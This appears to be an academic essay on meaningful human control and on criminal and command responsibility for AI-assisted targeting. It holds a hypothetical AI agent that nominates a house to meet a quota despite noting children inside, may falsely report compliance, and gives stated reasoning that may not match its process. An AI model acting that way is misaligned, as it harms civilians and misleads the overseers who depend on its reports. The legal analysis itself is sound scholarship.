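In March 2013 the British government told Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". Two years earlier, however, a Ministry of Defence doctrine note had said that it would be only a small technical step for an unmanned aircraft to fire on the basis of its own sensors, and that this could be entirely legal. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) exposed the weakness of the government's promise. Article 36 is a British campaign group that shares its name with the treaty article on reviewing new weapons. It pointed out that a human always sets some of the parameters of a mission, so that a promise of "human control" excludes very little. It asked the government to commit itself to "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and listed three requirements:

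- **Information.** The operator and the people planning the attack need to know about the target area, the mission, the weapon's likely effects and "why any specific object has been suggested as a target".
- **Action.** A human operator has to start the attack by a positive act.
- **Accountability.** Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its outcome.

In a later briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) added that control must amount to more than pressing a button in response to a computer's prompt. By this definition, the officer in the invented case probably lacks meaningful control. She acts and is accountable, but she cannot follow the pages meant to explain why the agent chose each target.

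Diplomats quickly adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" in discussions of autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, and many states welcomed the idea at a meeting in May 2014. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, explains that the idea appealed to governments because they could discuss control without technical expertise and without predicting how the technology would develop. It also fitted existing law, which already holds people responsible for attacks, and states could interpret it differently. Some took it to mean that a person must decide on every attack, while others thought that reliable design could provide enough control. UNIDIR did not think this ambiguity made the phrase unusable, since treaties already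 use undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering".

The United States objected to the phrase "meaningful human control". A 2012 Pentagon directive required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As the US Army lawyer Matthew Miller reports in *Command Responsibility* (2021), American delegates told the UN talks in 2019 that "meaningful human control" was ambiguous and obscured the real difficulties. They said the key issue was whether machines help to carry out what commanders and operators intend. More direct control does not always achieve this, because a guided missile may hit the intended target more reliably than a person aiming by hand. In a working paper, the United States (2019) also argued that the existing law of war was a comprehensive framework, and that autonomy could reduce civilian casualties and make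 incidents easier to investigate.

"Appropriate" is no more exact than "meaningful", and it gives the armed forces considerable discretion to decide what is appropriate. But "judgment" captures something that "control" can miss. An overseer who has a stop button but no idea when to press it has a kind of control, but cannot exercise judgment.

### The accountability gap at the UN

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), published with Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic shortly before a UN meeting in Geneva, brought the responsibility gap into these talks. It argued that programmers, manufacturers and military personnel could all escape liability for unlawful deaths caused by fully autonomous weapons, and it described obstacles in criminal and civil law. Sparrow had focused on the respect owed to the dead, but Human Rights Watch was at least as concerned with deterrence. In a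 passage that Harvard Law School quotes, it warned that "no accountability means no deterrence of future crimes". The worry is reasonable, though the threat of punishment deters only people who could have acted differently. If nobody could have foreseen what a weapon would do, convicting its commander would mainly teach other commanders to avoid such weapons.

In November 2019 the CCW states adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles. Ten dated from the previous year, and the new one, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, concerned interaction between humans and machines. Under another principle, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". Jenks thinks nobody could reasonably dispute this, but asks whether it follows that a human will always be responsible when something goes wrong. It does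 not, because ruling out the machine as a defendant does not establish that any person is guilty.

The principles do not mention meaningful human control, and they leave open how close to an attack a human decision has to be. The group of government experts' summary of that year's discussions records a view that human judgement must be close in time to the attack (CCW GGE, 2019). Article 36 (2019) criticised France and Germany for presenting the principles as a political declaration on autonomous weapons. States were still arguing about what kind of control was required when they turned to treaty drafts after 2021.

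### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" was popular among diplomats, but they had no theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) supplied one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They began with an account of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this account to people who act through machines, and derived two conditions that any system under meaningful human control must meet.

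They call the first condition tracking. The system must be demonstrably and verifiably responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software or hardware lie between the people and the effects. It must also respond to the facts that bear on those reasons. For example, it would register whether there were children at the target, and it would behave differently if the people using it had different reasons.

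A system can get the right answers and still fail this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was actually detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. In one version of the invented case, the AI agent also fails, because it nominated a house to fill a quota and not for any relevant human reason to attack it.

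Tracking does not guarantee good behaviour. A commander who wants an unlawful result might knowingly use a weapon that cannot comply with the law of war. The weapon would then track her reasons, and she would clearly be culpable.

The other condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must meet both of these requirements:

- She understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
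- She understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame her for how it affects the world, given her role.

The condition requires the same person to understand both what the system can do and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the armed forces are responsible for its use, and commanders who know they are responsible but overestimate what the weapon can do. Together, these people have all the necessary understanding, but none of them satisfies the condition.

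An overseer who cannot understand the system therefore does not meet this condition, even if she approves every attack and accepts the blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that being "in the loop" is not enough, and they doubt that commanders will generally do much better. They cite Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia tribunal, who listed what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that setting, whether the enemy could tamper with it and whether her staff could switch it off at once.

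But the tracing condition requires her to understand only what the system can do and what may result, not its reasoning in each case. The officer might meet it without understanding any of that reasoning, if she knew which kinds of target the agent gets wrong and under what conditions. Knowing only that it is wrong 5% of the time would probably not be enough. If she does not meet the condition, someone else still may, such as an engineer who knows the agent's limits and accepts responsibility for how it is used.

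If nobody does, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think there is arguably a responsibility gap. But their own examples suggest looking at earlier decisions before accepting that. A driver who is drunk or falls asleep at the wheel may be responsible because of an earlier choice. They say that a pilot should check beforehand that his aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do, and that if he cannot, through no fault of his own, responsibility may lie with people such as designers and inspectors. Similarly, whoever put an untrained officer in charge of the agent is at least a candidate for responsibility. This is a moral argument, and a prosecutor would still need an offence that fits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and that imposing it without them would be unfair and hard to enforce.

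### Control as what a commander needs

Miller proposed a definition that armed forces would find more familiar. Under the law, commanders must plan operations properly, limit what their forces may do and investigate when something goes wrong, but they do not have to control every pull of a trigger. He therefore defined meaningful human control as whatever control a commander needs to carry out these duties when using an autonomous weapon. She must be able to understand the weapon's capabilities and limits, explain them to her forces, and restrict at least where and when it operates. It must also be possible to investigate effectively why the weapon did something unexpected.

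His example is a weapon that hunts tanks and mistakes civilian objects for tanks slightly more often than a person would. The commander can confine it to a stretch of road far from any town, use it only at hours when few civilians travel, and put up roadblocks to keep them away. She can send helicopters with human pilots to the towns, where it is harder to tell fighters from civilians. If she wants to use the weapon closer to a town, she may need to mark areas where it must not fire, or have a person supervise it. If the enemy might jam the link to that supervisor, she may need to decide in advance whether the weapon should stop attacking when it loses contact.

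The proposal assumes that superior responsibility can be adapted to machines, although lawyers dispute whether a machine can be a subordinate. Miller accepts that a commander who took every reasonable precaution would not be liable for an unforeseeable accident, and compares such an accident to a satellite-guided bomb going astray because of an unexpected fault. He says this can happen only once, because the commander is then on notice. But an opaque weapon may have many different faults, and a commander who learns that it mistakes tractors for tanks has no warning that it will also misidentify an ambulance.

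Miller acknowledges that AI may be too complex for the investigations he requires to establish why a system acted as it did. He concludes that "understandable AI" will be essential, and that without it commanders will probably have to restrict these weapons severely or stop using them. So under his definition, commanders need not follow the machine's reasoning, provided that investigators can do so afterwards.

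That may demand too much. Investigators could show the weapon thousands of pictures of tractors, in different light and from different angles, and find out when it makes the mistake. They would then know what to avoid without having to understand how the weapon works internally or why it makes the mistake.

### Whether known limits can replace reasoning

How much it helps to know an agent's limits depends on how its errors are distributed. Suppose 100 of the officer's 120 nominations are vehicles in open country, with one error, and 20 are houses, with five errors. The overall error rate is 5%, but the rate is 1% for vehicles and 25% for houses. If she knows this pattern from testing, she can reject all the houses and cut the expected number of mistakes from six to one, though she would also reject 15 valid targets.

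If the errors are spread evenly, the same policy prevents only one mistake and gives up 19 valid targets. Restricting the agent by place or type of target then achieves little more than using it less. To do better, the officer needs evidence about each nomination. The agent's reasoning could provide this if it were readable and true, but so could a source independent of the agent, such as a video feed that the officer has time to watch.

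Test results are also reliable only if the tests resemble the conditions of use. The wolf classifier would have done very well on more pictures of wolves in snow. Someone who discovered that it relied on the snow would know when not to trust it, and that discovery is knowledge of its reasoning, at least in outline. So finding a system's limits may require some understanding of how it works, though the overseer need not have that understanding herself. She would only need a warning that the classifier cannot distinguish a wolf from a husky against the same background.

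Machines that keep learning make this harder. Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, distinguishes training on a type of weapon from familiarity with a particular unit. In his example, a machine was used in combat in the Caucasus, where snipers often used houses with certain features. In a later war, it detects a similar house and destroys it, killing ten civilians. The officers had used the same model before without trouble, but they did not know what this unit had learned. Anyone who relies on a known error rate therefore has to check that it still applies to the particular system they are using.

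*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) suggests that commanders work with a system in simulations, slowing down its decisions so that they can examine each one, and then authorise in advance what it may do. This would teach an overseer much more about how the system behaves, but slowing the system down would not make an unreadable neural network readable, and real battles will differ from the simulated ones. Jenks doubts that every commander can be properly informed. He points out that some unpredictability may be useful against an enemy, and that other people have set a system's tolerance for risk before it reaches the commander.

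People planning an operation can often rely on knowing a system's limits instead of following its reasoning. That knowledge is a much poorer substitute for an officer who must decide about one house and has only an error rate for houses in general, because she cannot work out from that rate who is inside.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system may be blamed for a failure she had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its builders. Elish compared the operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

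One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it had closed. They were relying on a control panel light that showed only that the system had signaled the valve to close. They received much of the blame for the accident. An overseer who trusts an AI agent's clear but false explanation could be blamed in the same way.

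Elish's warning applies to the attempts to close the responsibility gap. Sparrow feared that an army would hold the commander responsible simply because somebody had to be. A rule that a human must approve every strike can have the same effect. If an army adopts Article 36's requirements of action and accountability but not its requirement of information, it formally closes the gap, but the officer must approve each strike and answer for the result without knowing why the agent chose the target.

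However, an overseer who does not understand the system is not necessarily a crumple zone. Elish was concerned with blame that falls on people with little control, and the officer can refuse a nomination. If she had the time and authority to refuse this one, and good reason to think it was wrong, she bears some of the blame.

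## Whether an AI system can be a subordinate: the debate since 2016

If a prosecutor cannot show that the officer in the hypothetical case intended to kill civilians, or knew that she would, he has a good reason to call the AI agent her subordinate. Under the Rome Statute, he could then argue that she failed to stop the agent when she should have known what it was doing. This works only if the agent is something a superior can command and what it did is a crime. Lawyers have debated both points since about 2016.

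### The case for a machine subordinate

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) makes a detailed case for treating a machine as a subordinate. It concerns software that attacks computer networks and chooses some of its own targets. A commander who releases such a weapon into a changing network may neither intend nor foresee the harm it does, so she is hard to convict as a perpetrator. Buchan and Tsagourias therefore turn to superior responsibility.

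They accept that this doctrine developed around relations between people, but argue that a commander's relationship with an autonomous weapon "resembles and replicates" her relationship with her soldiers. Soldiers also make their own decisions, but they are subordinates because they act within a system of command that sets their tasks and limits and supervises them. An autonomous weapon operates within the same system, though its commander controls it by technical means.

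The trial judges in the Bemba case listed ten signs that a commander has effective control. Buchan and Tsagourias think most of them apply to these weapons, because a commander can give a weapon orders, change its task, monitor it, replace it and withdraw it. Her control is effective if she can watch the weapon constantly and abort its mission. It is doubtful if the weapon acts too fast for her to intervene, if it sends back more data than she can absorb, or if she cannot communicate with it. For example, the people who released Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant, could not communicate with it afterwards because the plant's network had no connection to the internet.

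Opacity is therefore a problem even for lawyers who accept that a machine can be a subordinate. Buchan and Tsagourias say that a court cannot infer that a commander knew of a coming crime if the weapon's reports were "incomplete, unintelligible, or unmanageable". They are stricter about what she should have known. Lack of technical expertise is no excuse, they say, and a reasonable commander would not deploy a weapon that she had not tested or whose behaviour she could not reliably predict. That rule makes sense for whoever chose the agent, but the officer did not choose it.

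Soldiers ignoring orders is evidence that their commander lacks control. Buchan and Tsagourias think a weapon that behaves in a way its commander did not expect or want has usually not disobeyed, because it is still carrying out the order and has only processed the information differently. They make an exception for a "rogue" weapon that pursues its own goal outside the commander's framework. The commander does not control such a weapon, so she is not responsible for it as a superior.

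This has an odd result in the version of the invented case where the agent nominated a house to fill a quota. If the officer's commander set the quota, the agent was carrying out an order in a terrible way, and the chain of command remains responsible. If the agent came up with the quota itself, which many people would find more alarming, it might count as rogue, and no one would be responsible as its superior.

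Other lawyers would change the doctrine instead of reinterpreting it. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, cites Peter Margulies (2017) and Neha Jain (2016) as proposing new versions that could cover some forms of machine criminality. This makes it clearer how much the existing law has to change, but a court could not fairly apply a new version to strikes that took place before it became law.

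### Scharf and Bazzy's digital subordinates

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, extend the idea to decision support systems, which only recommend targets. They want courts to treat such software as a "digital subordinate" because it influences decisions within the chain of command and is more than a weapon. They believe judges could do this without a new treaty. They doubt that states would agree to one, and warn that negotiations might weaken the Geneva Conventions.

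In their account, a commander has to train her subordinates, step in to prevent violations and discipline offenders. For software, training means designing it to comply with the law of war, testing it and correcting its errors. Stepping in means monitoring it and being able to halt it. Discipline makes no sense for software, so they would apply it to the people responsible for the system.

They also count many more people as commanders. Developers, procurement officers and operators would each be a *de facto* commander of a different layer of the system. They argue that when software filters the possible targets, much of the discretion moves from people on the battlefield to those who chose the training data and set the thresholds. This is often true. An engineer who decides how much evidence the agent needs before it nominates a person may have more influence over who dies than an officer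 who has six minutes to review each nomination.

But the doctrine requires effective control. Buchan and Tsagourias, who want to apply it to machines, point out that international courts have consistently held that influence, however strong, is not enough. They would treat a programmer as a commander only in very exceptional circumstances, such as when he makes the final programming decisions and the operational commander relies on them without question. They exclude manufacturers, developers and the officials who approve a weapon for military use. For example, a developer who left the project a year before a strike could not have stopped the agent from carrying it out.

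The negligence standard that Scharf and Bazzy want to use is also hard to apply to civilians, because the Rome Statute reserves it for commanders. If a court did not accept a civilian developer as a commander, the more lenient rule for other superiors would apply.

They argue that discipline has to fall on humans because the software has no agency or intent and does not make decisions autonomously. Those are equally good reasons to doubt that it is a subordinate. They also acknowledge that a commander can intervene effectively only if the system is explainable, so their proposal would be hardest to apply to an overseer who does not understand the system.

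### Control over people and control over tools

Spadaro rejects the whole approach, starting with the wording of the law. Additional Protocol I deals with commanders' duties towards members of the armed forces and "other persons under their control". The Rome Statute refers to "forces" and "subordinates", and she follows a leading commentary in reading "forces" as organised armed forces and groups. She concludes that the relationship is between people. A commander can delegate authority to a soldier but not to a weapon, because only the soldier has legal duties. In a study she cites, staff at the Dutch Ministry of Defence attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator, but she argues that this does not make the weapon the legal equivalent of a soldier.

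States could overcome this objection by amending the treaty, but a court would find it harder to do so by interpretation. Treating a weapon as a subordinate because it resembles a soldier is reasoning by analogy, and the Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime that way. A defence lawyer would say that the same caution should apply to the rules on who is responsible for a crime.

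Spadaro next considers the signs of control from the Bemba trial. Several make sense only for people, including the power to promote and discipline them and the commander's role in representing their ideology. The signs that do fit an autonomous weapon, such as the power to withdraw it or confine it to an area, fit every other weapon too. Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, calls the landmine "quintessentially autonomous" because it operates entirely on its own once laid, yet nobody thinks a minefield is under the command of the officer who ordered it.

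She also relies on Corn's account of responsible command, the older principle behind superior responsibility. He describes soldiers as autonomous weapon systems, since no commander can make every decision for them. The law lets them fight because their commanders shape their judgment through training and the culture of the unit. Corn compares an autonomous weapon to a replacement soldier who arrives in combat straight from basic training. The commander has had no time to train the soldier, but the soldier starts to absorb the unit's culture on arrival. The weapon does not, and its commander has to take its judgment "on faith". Spadaro adds that the threat of punishment can deter soldiers when training is not enough, whereas nobody can threaten a machine.

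She then argues that this rules out effective control altogether, because a superior must be able to punish subordinates or report them to the authorities, and neither is possible with a machine. This is the least convincing part of her reply, because the tribunals defined effective control as the ability to prevent *or* punish crimes, and the officer can prevent a strike by refusing to approve it. The Rome Statute also uses the word "repress", which the Bemba trial judges took to include restraining or holding back. Buchan and Tsagourias reasonably say that a commander can restrain a weapon by correcting its code or taking it out of service.

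### The missing underlying crime

Spadaro's remaining objection is the hardest to answer. A superior is responsible only if a subordinate has committed a crime or is about to. War crimes require a guilty mind, which a machine does not have, so even if the agent were a subordinate, it would have committed no crime for the officer to answer for.

Buchan and Tsagourias offer two ways round this. One is that a weapon can have the necessary mental state. Under the Rome Statute, a person has knowledge if she is aware that a circumstance exists or that a result will normally follow. They argue that a weapon that has sensed a target is aware of it, and that a weapon programmed to destroy the target can be virtually certain of the result. Spadaro answers that a guilty mind implies blame, and that only people can be to blame. The argument also seems far too broad, since a landmine could be said to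 be aware of a footstep.

The solution they prefer is to drop the requirement of a guilty mind and treat the wrongful act alone as the underlying crime. They give several reasons:

- A commander does not need to know exactly who committed the crimes or all their details.
- She must intervene before a crime is complete, when some of its elements are still missing.
- If a mentally ill soldier kills civilians, his illness may excuse him, but his commander can still be responsible for failing to stop him.
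- A superior is punished for her own neglect of duty, so the state of mind of the person who did the killing matters less.

Spadaro replies that an excuse such as mental illness is exceptional, while a machine can never form a guilty mind. She also notes that most scholars and judges think a superior is responsible for the subordinates' crimes rather than for a separate offence of neglect. The main ruling cited for the neglect theory, from the Yugoslavia tribunal's *Halilović* trial, also requires a crime by subordinates. The judges held that a commander is responsible for his failure to act "because of the crimes committed by his subordinates".

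The other reasons are not strong. If soldiers find prisoners shot with their hands tied, a court can infer that the killers acted deliberately, even if it never learns their names. And a commander's duty to intervene early does not make her guilty of a crime that never happens.

A greater difficulty is that the crimes in question are attacks, and whether an attack is a crime often depends on what the attacker knew and intended. When a missile destroys a house and kills the family inside, the attack may have been a war crime, a lawful attack on a fighter or an honest mistake. The Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges faced a similar problem in the Krnojelac case, where a beating was torture only if the guard had a prohibited purpose. If courts ignored the attacker's state of mind, they would have no good way to separate war crimes from accidents, and many mistaken strikes would count as underlying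 crimes, including those carried out entirely by people.

### The officer as the subordinate

In Spadaro's view, superior responsibility can still apply when armies use AI. The officer is a person, so she can be her commander's subordinate, and he can be responsible if she commits a crime. But if she honestly believed that a fighter was in the house, she lacked the guilty mind for the war crime of attacking civilians, so her commander cannot be responsible for that crime. Spadaro thinks it would be unfair to blame an operator who could not have stopped the weapon, or who could not understand it because its workings are inexplicable, and even more unfair to convict the operator's superior on the basis of that blame.

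But the officer's honest mistake can also protect a commander who does not deserve it. Suppose he has read reports that the agent nominates houses without any evidence that fighters are inside, and does not tell her. She approves the next house in good faith. He is not guilty as her superior, because she committed no crime. A prosecutor might instead accuse him of committing the crime through her, which the Rome Statute allows even when the person used is innocent. That charge requires intent and knowledge, so if he had negligently left the reports unread, he would probably not be guilty on either basis. The "should have known" standard seems designed for such negligence, but it applies only if somebody below him has committed a crime.

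Buchan and Tsagourias's wrongful-act theory would apply to the officer's superior even if a machine cannot be a subordinate, because the officer would be the subordinate and her mistaken strike the wrongful act. Most of their reasons come from cases about human subordinates. The objection remains that this would treat an honest mistake as a crime.

Superior responsibility works much better when the person using the system is guilty. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, gives the example of a superior who learns that a junior commander is using autonomous weapons for unlawful attacks. The superior must stop the attacks and punish the junior commander, just as he would if the weapons were rifles. Saxon argues that armies should require these weapons to have an override that lets superiors shut them down, and that a superior who fails to use it should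 be criminally liable. He recognises that a machine may act too quickly for anyone to stop it in time. In that case, the superior must deactivate it as soon as practicable after learning of the misuse.

Saxon expects that these superiors will find it hard to claim ignorance, because armies that can afford autonomous weapons can also afford to monitor them. But he warns that a commander may have a great deal of data without knowing what is in it.

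The doctrine can also apply when a system stays in use after an honest mistake. Spadaro explains that the first malfunction may leave both operator and superior innocent, but it puts them on notice. If the operator keeps using the faulty system with the guilty mind required for a war crime, a superior who knows or should know this and does nothing can be convicted. To avoid that, the superior may have to suspend use of the system until it is fixed.

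The requirement that the operator have a guilty mind is easy to overlook. Suppose that, after three reports of civilians killed by mistake, the officer sees a serious risk that the next nomination is wrong and approves it anyway. She is reckless, but that may not be enough to convict her at the ICC, because its appeal judges have interpreted "intent and knowledge" as requiring virtual certainty about future events. If she is not guilty, her commander could not be convicted as her superior either, even though he had read the same three reports and the standard of fault for commanders is lower.

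Holding a programmer's superior responsible is harder. Spadaro says that the prosecutor would first have to attribute a war crime to the programmer, which means proving that she had a guilty mind and that her work caused the crime and was connected to an armed conflict. She may have written the code in peacetime, before there was any conflict.

### AI agents that report and delegate

Much of this debate has been about weapons. An AI agent can resemble a soldier more closely than a weapon does, since it may take instructions in ordinary language, report on its progress and hand parts of its task to other agents. The table applies some of the signs of control from the Bemba trial to a landmine and to such an agent.

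| Sign of effective control | Landmine | AI agent that reports and delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Power to give orders | None once someone has laid it | The overseer can give new instructions during the task |
| Whether orders are followed | Does not arise | She can compare its actions with her instructions |
| Power to change the command structure | None | She may be able to change which agents direct which |
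| Power to remove or withdraw | Someone can dig it up | She can pause or replace it |
| Power to discipline | None | She can have it retrained, but cannot punish it |

Spadaro's claim that the relevant signs apply to any weapon is less persuasive here, because an overseer can give an agent an instruction and check whether it complied, which she cannot do with a landmine. Corn's argument about faith is also weaker, because an overseer in the field may be able to correct an agent's behaviour. If she tells it to stop nominating houses without video evidence, it may comply from then on.

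This is still quite different from training a soldier. The agent might obey in the cases she had in mind but ignore the instruction in others, and it might falsely report that it had complied. An overseer who cannot follow its reasoning would have to check what it actually nominated.

Delegation could make the officer responsible for more than one agent. Saxon notes that superiors can be responsible for both direct and distant subordinates, as long as they have effective control over them. If one agent directs fifty others and the officer can stop them all by stopping it, she arguably controls all fifty-one. Her control over the fifty is much more doubtful if they would carry on without it. The trial judges in Bemba treated intermediaries who prevent a commander from exercising control as evidence that the commander lacks it.

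The rest of Spadaro's argument is stronger. An agent that takes orders is still not a person, and shutting it down is not a punishment. Most importantly, there is still no underlying crime. Suppose the agent writes that children are sleeping in the house and that it will nominate the house anyway to meet its quota. In a soldier's diary, that would be strong evidence of a guilty mind. But what an agent writes may not reflect the process that produced the nomination. Even if it did, a court would have to find a guilty mind in something it could not blame. The sentence would be much more useful as evidence against the officer, if she had read it before approving the strike.

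### The costs of stretching the doctrine

*Command Responsibility in Military AI Contexts*, by Ann-Katrien Oimann and Adriana Salatino (2024), examines the risks and advantages of extending the doctrine to military AI. The main attraction is deterrence. Scharf and Bazzy expect commanders to deploy AI more responsibly if they can be convicted for failing to discover what it was doing.

Spadaro objects to treating an AI system as a subordinate. Critics already complain that people can be convicted under superior responsibility of crimes far worse than their own failings. If no human had committed the underlying crime, she argues, the person nominally in control would always be liable, which would conflict with the principle that there should be no punishment without fault. She quotes Rebecca Crootof's view that it would be unjust to convict commanders for the actions of a weapon they "can neither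 predict nor punish". This objection is stronger for the officer, who was given the agent, than for a commander who chose it knowing it was unpredictable.

Blame may also fall on the wrong people. Scharf and Bazzy want developers and procurement officers to share the responsibility. But those defendants can argue more easily than the officer who clicked "approve" that they had no effective control on the day of the strike. A rule meant to reach everyone involved could therefore lead mainly to convictions of the people nearest the machine, as Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone would predict.

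Because a commander can do so little to shape an autonomous weapon's judgment, Corn would shift responsibility from commanders in the field to the people who decide to buy and field the weapon. He calls this "procurement responsibility" but admits that present doctrine will not support it, because procurement officials rarely command anyone. Saxon accepts that such an official might be punished for knowingly approving a flawed system, or for recklessly approving one without checking it. But he objects that convicting an official who had done neither would amount to strict liability.

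James Kraska takes a broader approach in *Command Accountability for AI Weapons Systems in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021). As Spadaro describes it, Kraska's concept of command accountability includes administrative and other non-judicial measures as well as criminal responsibility. An army could then remove a commander who did not read the reports about the agent, without having to show that the commander or the agent had committed a crime. But the army would make this decision itself, and it might prefer not to draw attention to a system it had chosen to buy.

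## What the person who deploys or approves must have known: the debate since 2016

If an AI agent cannot be a subordinate, the prosecutor has to accuse the officer of committing a war crime herself. He can no longer rely on the "should have known" standard for commanders and has to prove what she actually knew or believed when she approved the strike.

He should have little trouble showing that the attack was hers. *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (Gaeta, 2024) argues that the user of an autonomous weapon carries out the attack even when the system fails and strikes something she did not intend. This is even clearer for an officer who approves each target. But as Zamani explains, someone who contributes to an attack is legally responsible for it only if they acted with intent, knowledge or recklessness. In *The Combatant's Stance* (2016), the legal scholar Jens David Ohlin argued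 that commanders can perpetrate war crimes through autonomous weapons. Much of the debate since has been about whether they would have the necessary guilty mind.

### What the two treaties require

Article 30 of the Rome Statute sets the default rule of "intent and knowledge". A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or "is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". She knows of a circumstance if she is aware that it exists. Because the wording is "will" rather than "may", ICC judges require virtual certainty that the consequence will occur.

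Two war crimes are especially relevant to the officer. The first is intentionally directing attacks against civilians. Pre-trial judges in the case of the Congolese rebel leader Germain Katanga said in 2008 that this crime primarily covers people who aim at civilians. The second is launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive compared with the overall military advantage expected. Bo and colleagues point out that neither crime requires anyone to die, so in principle a prosecutor could charge an approval that led to a missed shot.

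Additional Protocol I does require death or injury, but its mental standard, "wilfully", is wider. The Yugoslavia tribunal interpreted it in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo while their snipers and artillery killed civilians. The trial judges held in 2003 that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. They added that the prosecutor must show that the accused knew or should have known that the victims were civilians and, if there was doubt, that no reasonable person could have believed they were combatants. "Should have known" fits awkwardly with recklessness because it seems to cover someone who never noticed the risk. Later judgments also counted recklessness as wilful, though Bo and colleagues report that lawyers still debate the point.

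The officer's guilt may therefore depend on where she is tried. A national court may apply a lower standard than the ICC, and some states punish certain war crimes committed through negligence. Chatham House notes that states are free to set standards below intent, but thinks the seriousness of the label "international crime" weighs against convicting anyone without fault.

The ICC might close the gap by adopting a lower standard, *dolus eventualis*, which is met when a person foresees a likely harm and accepts it. Marta Bo's *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021) considers standards of this kind for indiscriminate attacks in which people use semi-autonomous weapons or rely on AI to choose targets. According to the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, Bo concluded that even these standards would not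 be met in most situations, partly because autonomy changes the conditions in which people think and decide.

Lowering the standard would help a prosecutor less than one might expect. The officer may foresee that some nominations will be wrong but sincerely trust that this one is right. Many civil law systems treat someone who sees a risk but trusts that the harm will not happen as merely negligent. Such trust is easy when the agent is right 95% of the time.

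### The defence of mistake

Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excludes responsibility only if it negates the mental element of the crime. The officer's honest belief that there was a fighter in the house would negate that element. The article does not require her belief to be reasonable, although judges are less likely to believe she held an absurd one.

Scharf and Bazzy ask instead whether relying on faulty AI intelligence was a "reasonable mistake of fact". They suggest that liability may depend on whether the reliance was justified, given the system's known limitations. This test is close to the one in Galić but harder on the accused than Article 32.

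Suppose the agent falsely wrote that a man in the house had fired rockets that morning. An officer who believed it would have a good defence under either test, but her defence would be weaker under Galić if her training had warned her that the agent's stated reasoning is often unreliable. Under Article 32, the warning would matter only as evidence that she did not believe what she read.

### Near-certainty about the shift and confidence about the strike

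The agent's error rate makes it harder to say what the officer believed. If 5% of its nominations are wrong, she should expect six mistakes in 120 approvals. If one mistake makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance of at least one is about 99.8% (1 − 0.95¹²⁰). Yet each nomination she approves is 95% likely to be right. She can be practically certain that she will approve a strike on a civilian during the shift, and still have good reason to think, at each approval, that she is not doing so.

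| Mental state | All 120 approvals | The strike on the family |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | She does not want to strike any civilian | She means to strike a fighter |
| Knowledge | She is practically certain that some targets are civilians | She thinks this target is probably a fighter |
| Recklessness | She accepts about six mistaken strikes, which is reckless if she has no good justification | She accepts a 5% risk of a mistake, which is reckless if she has no good justification |
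| Negligence | She misses a pattern in the errors that a careful officer would have seen | She misses a sign of error that a careful officer would have seen |

A prosecutor would like to treat the shift as a single attack, so that he could say she knew. He might compare her to someone who puts one poisoned bottle among 120 on a shop's shelves. Nobody would accept the defence that each customer would probably be safe, because the poisoner knows that someone will die, even without knowing who.

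But the officer, unlike the poisoner, has a lawful purpose for every strike and does not know which nominations are wrong. In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), the American criminal law scholar Kenneth Simons argued that it is usually less culpable to know that a large or repeated activity will almost certainly harm someone than to know that a particular act will. Otherwise, a builder who puts up enough tower blocks would count as knowingly killing the workers who die in accidents.

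Adding the approvals together would also have strange results. If mistakes are independent, the probability of at least one passes 50% at the 14th approval and 99% at the 90th. It would be odd if the 90th approval made the officer a war criminal when she had taken the same care over the first. An army could also keep its officers below the threshold by giving twelve of them ten nominations each. Each officer would then have only a 40% chance of approving at least one mistake, but just as many civilians would die.

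The assumption of independence may be wrong as well. Gaeta cites the weapons analyst Paul Scharre's warning that identical weapons are likely to share any software flaw. Suppose the agent's outputs come in runs of 20 that are either all right or all wrong. The average is still six mistakes per shift, but the chance of at least one falls to about 26%. A prosecutor who relies on the 99.8% figure would therefore have to prove how the errors are distributed and that the officer knew it.

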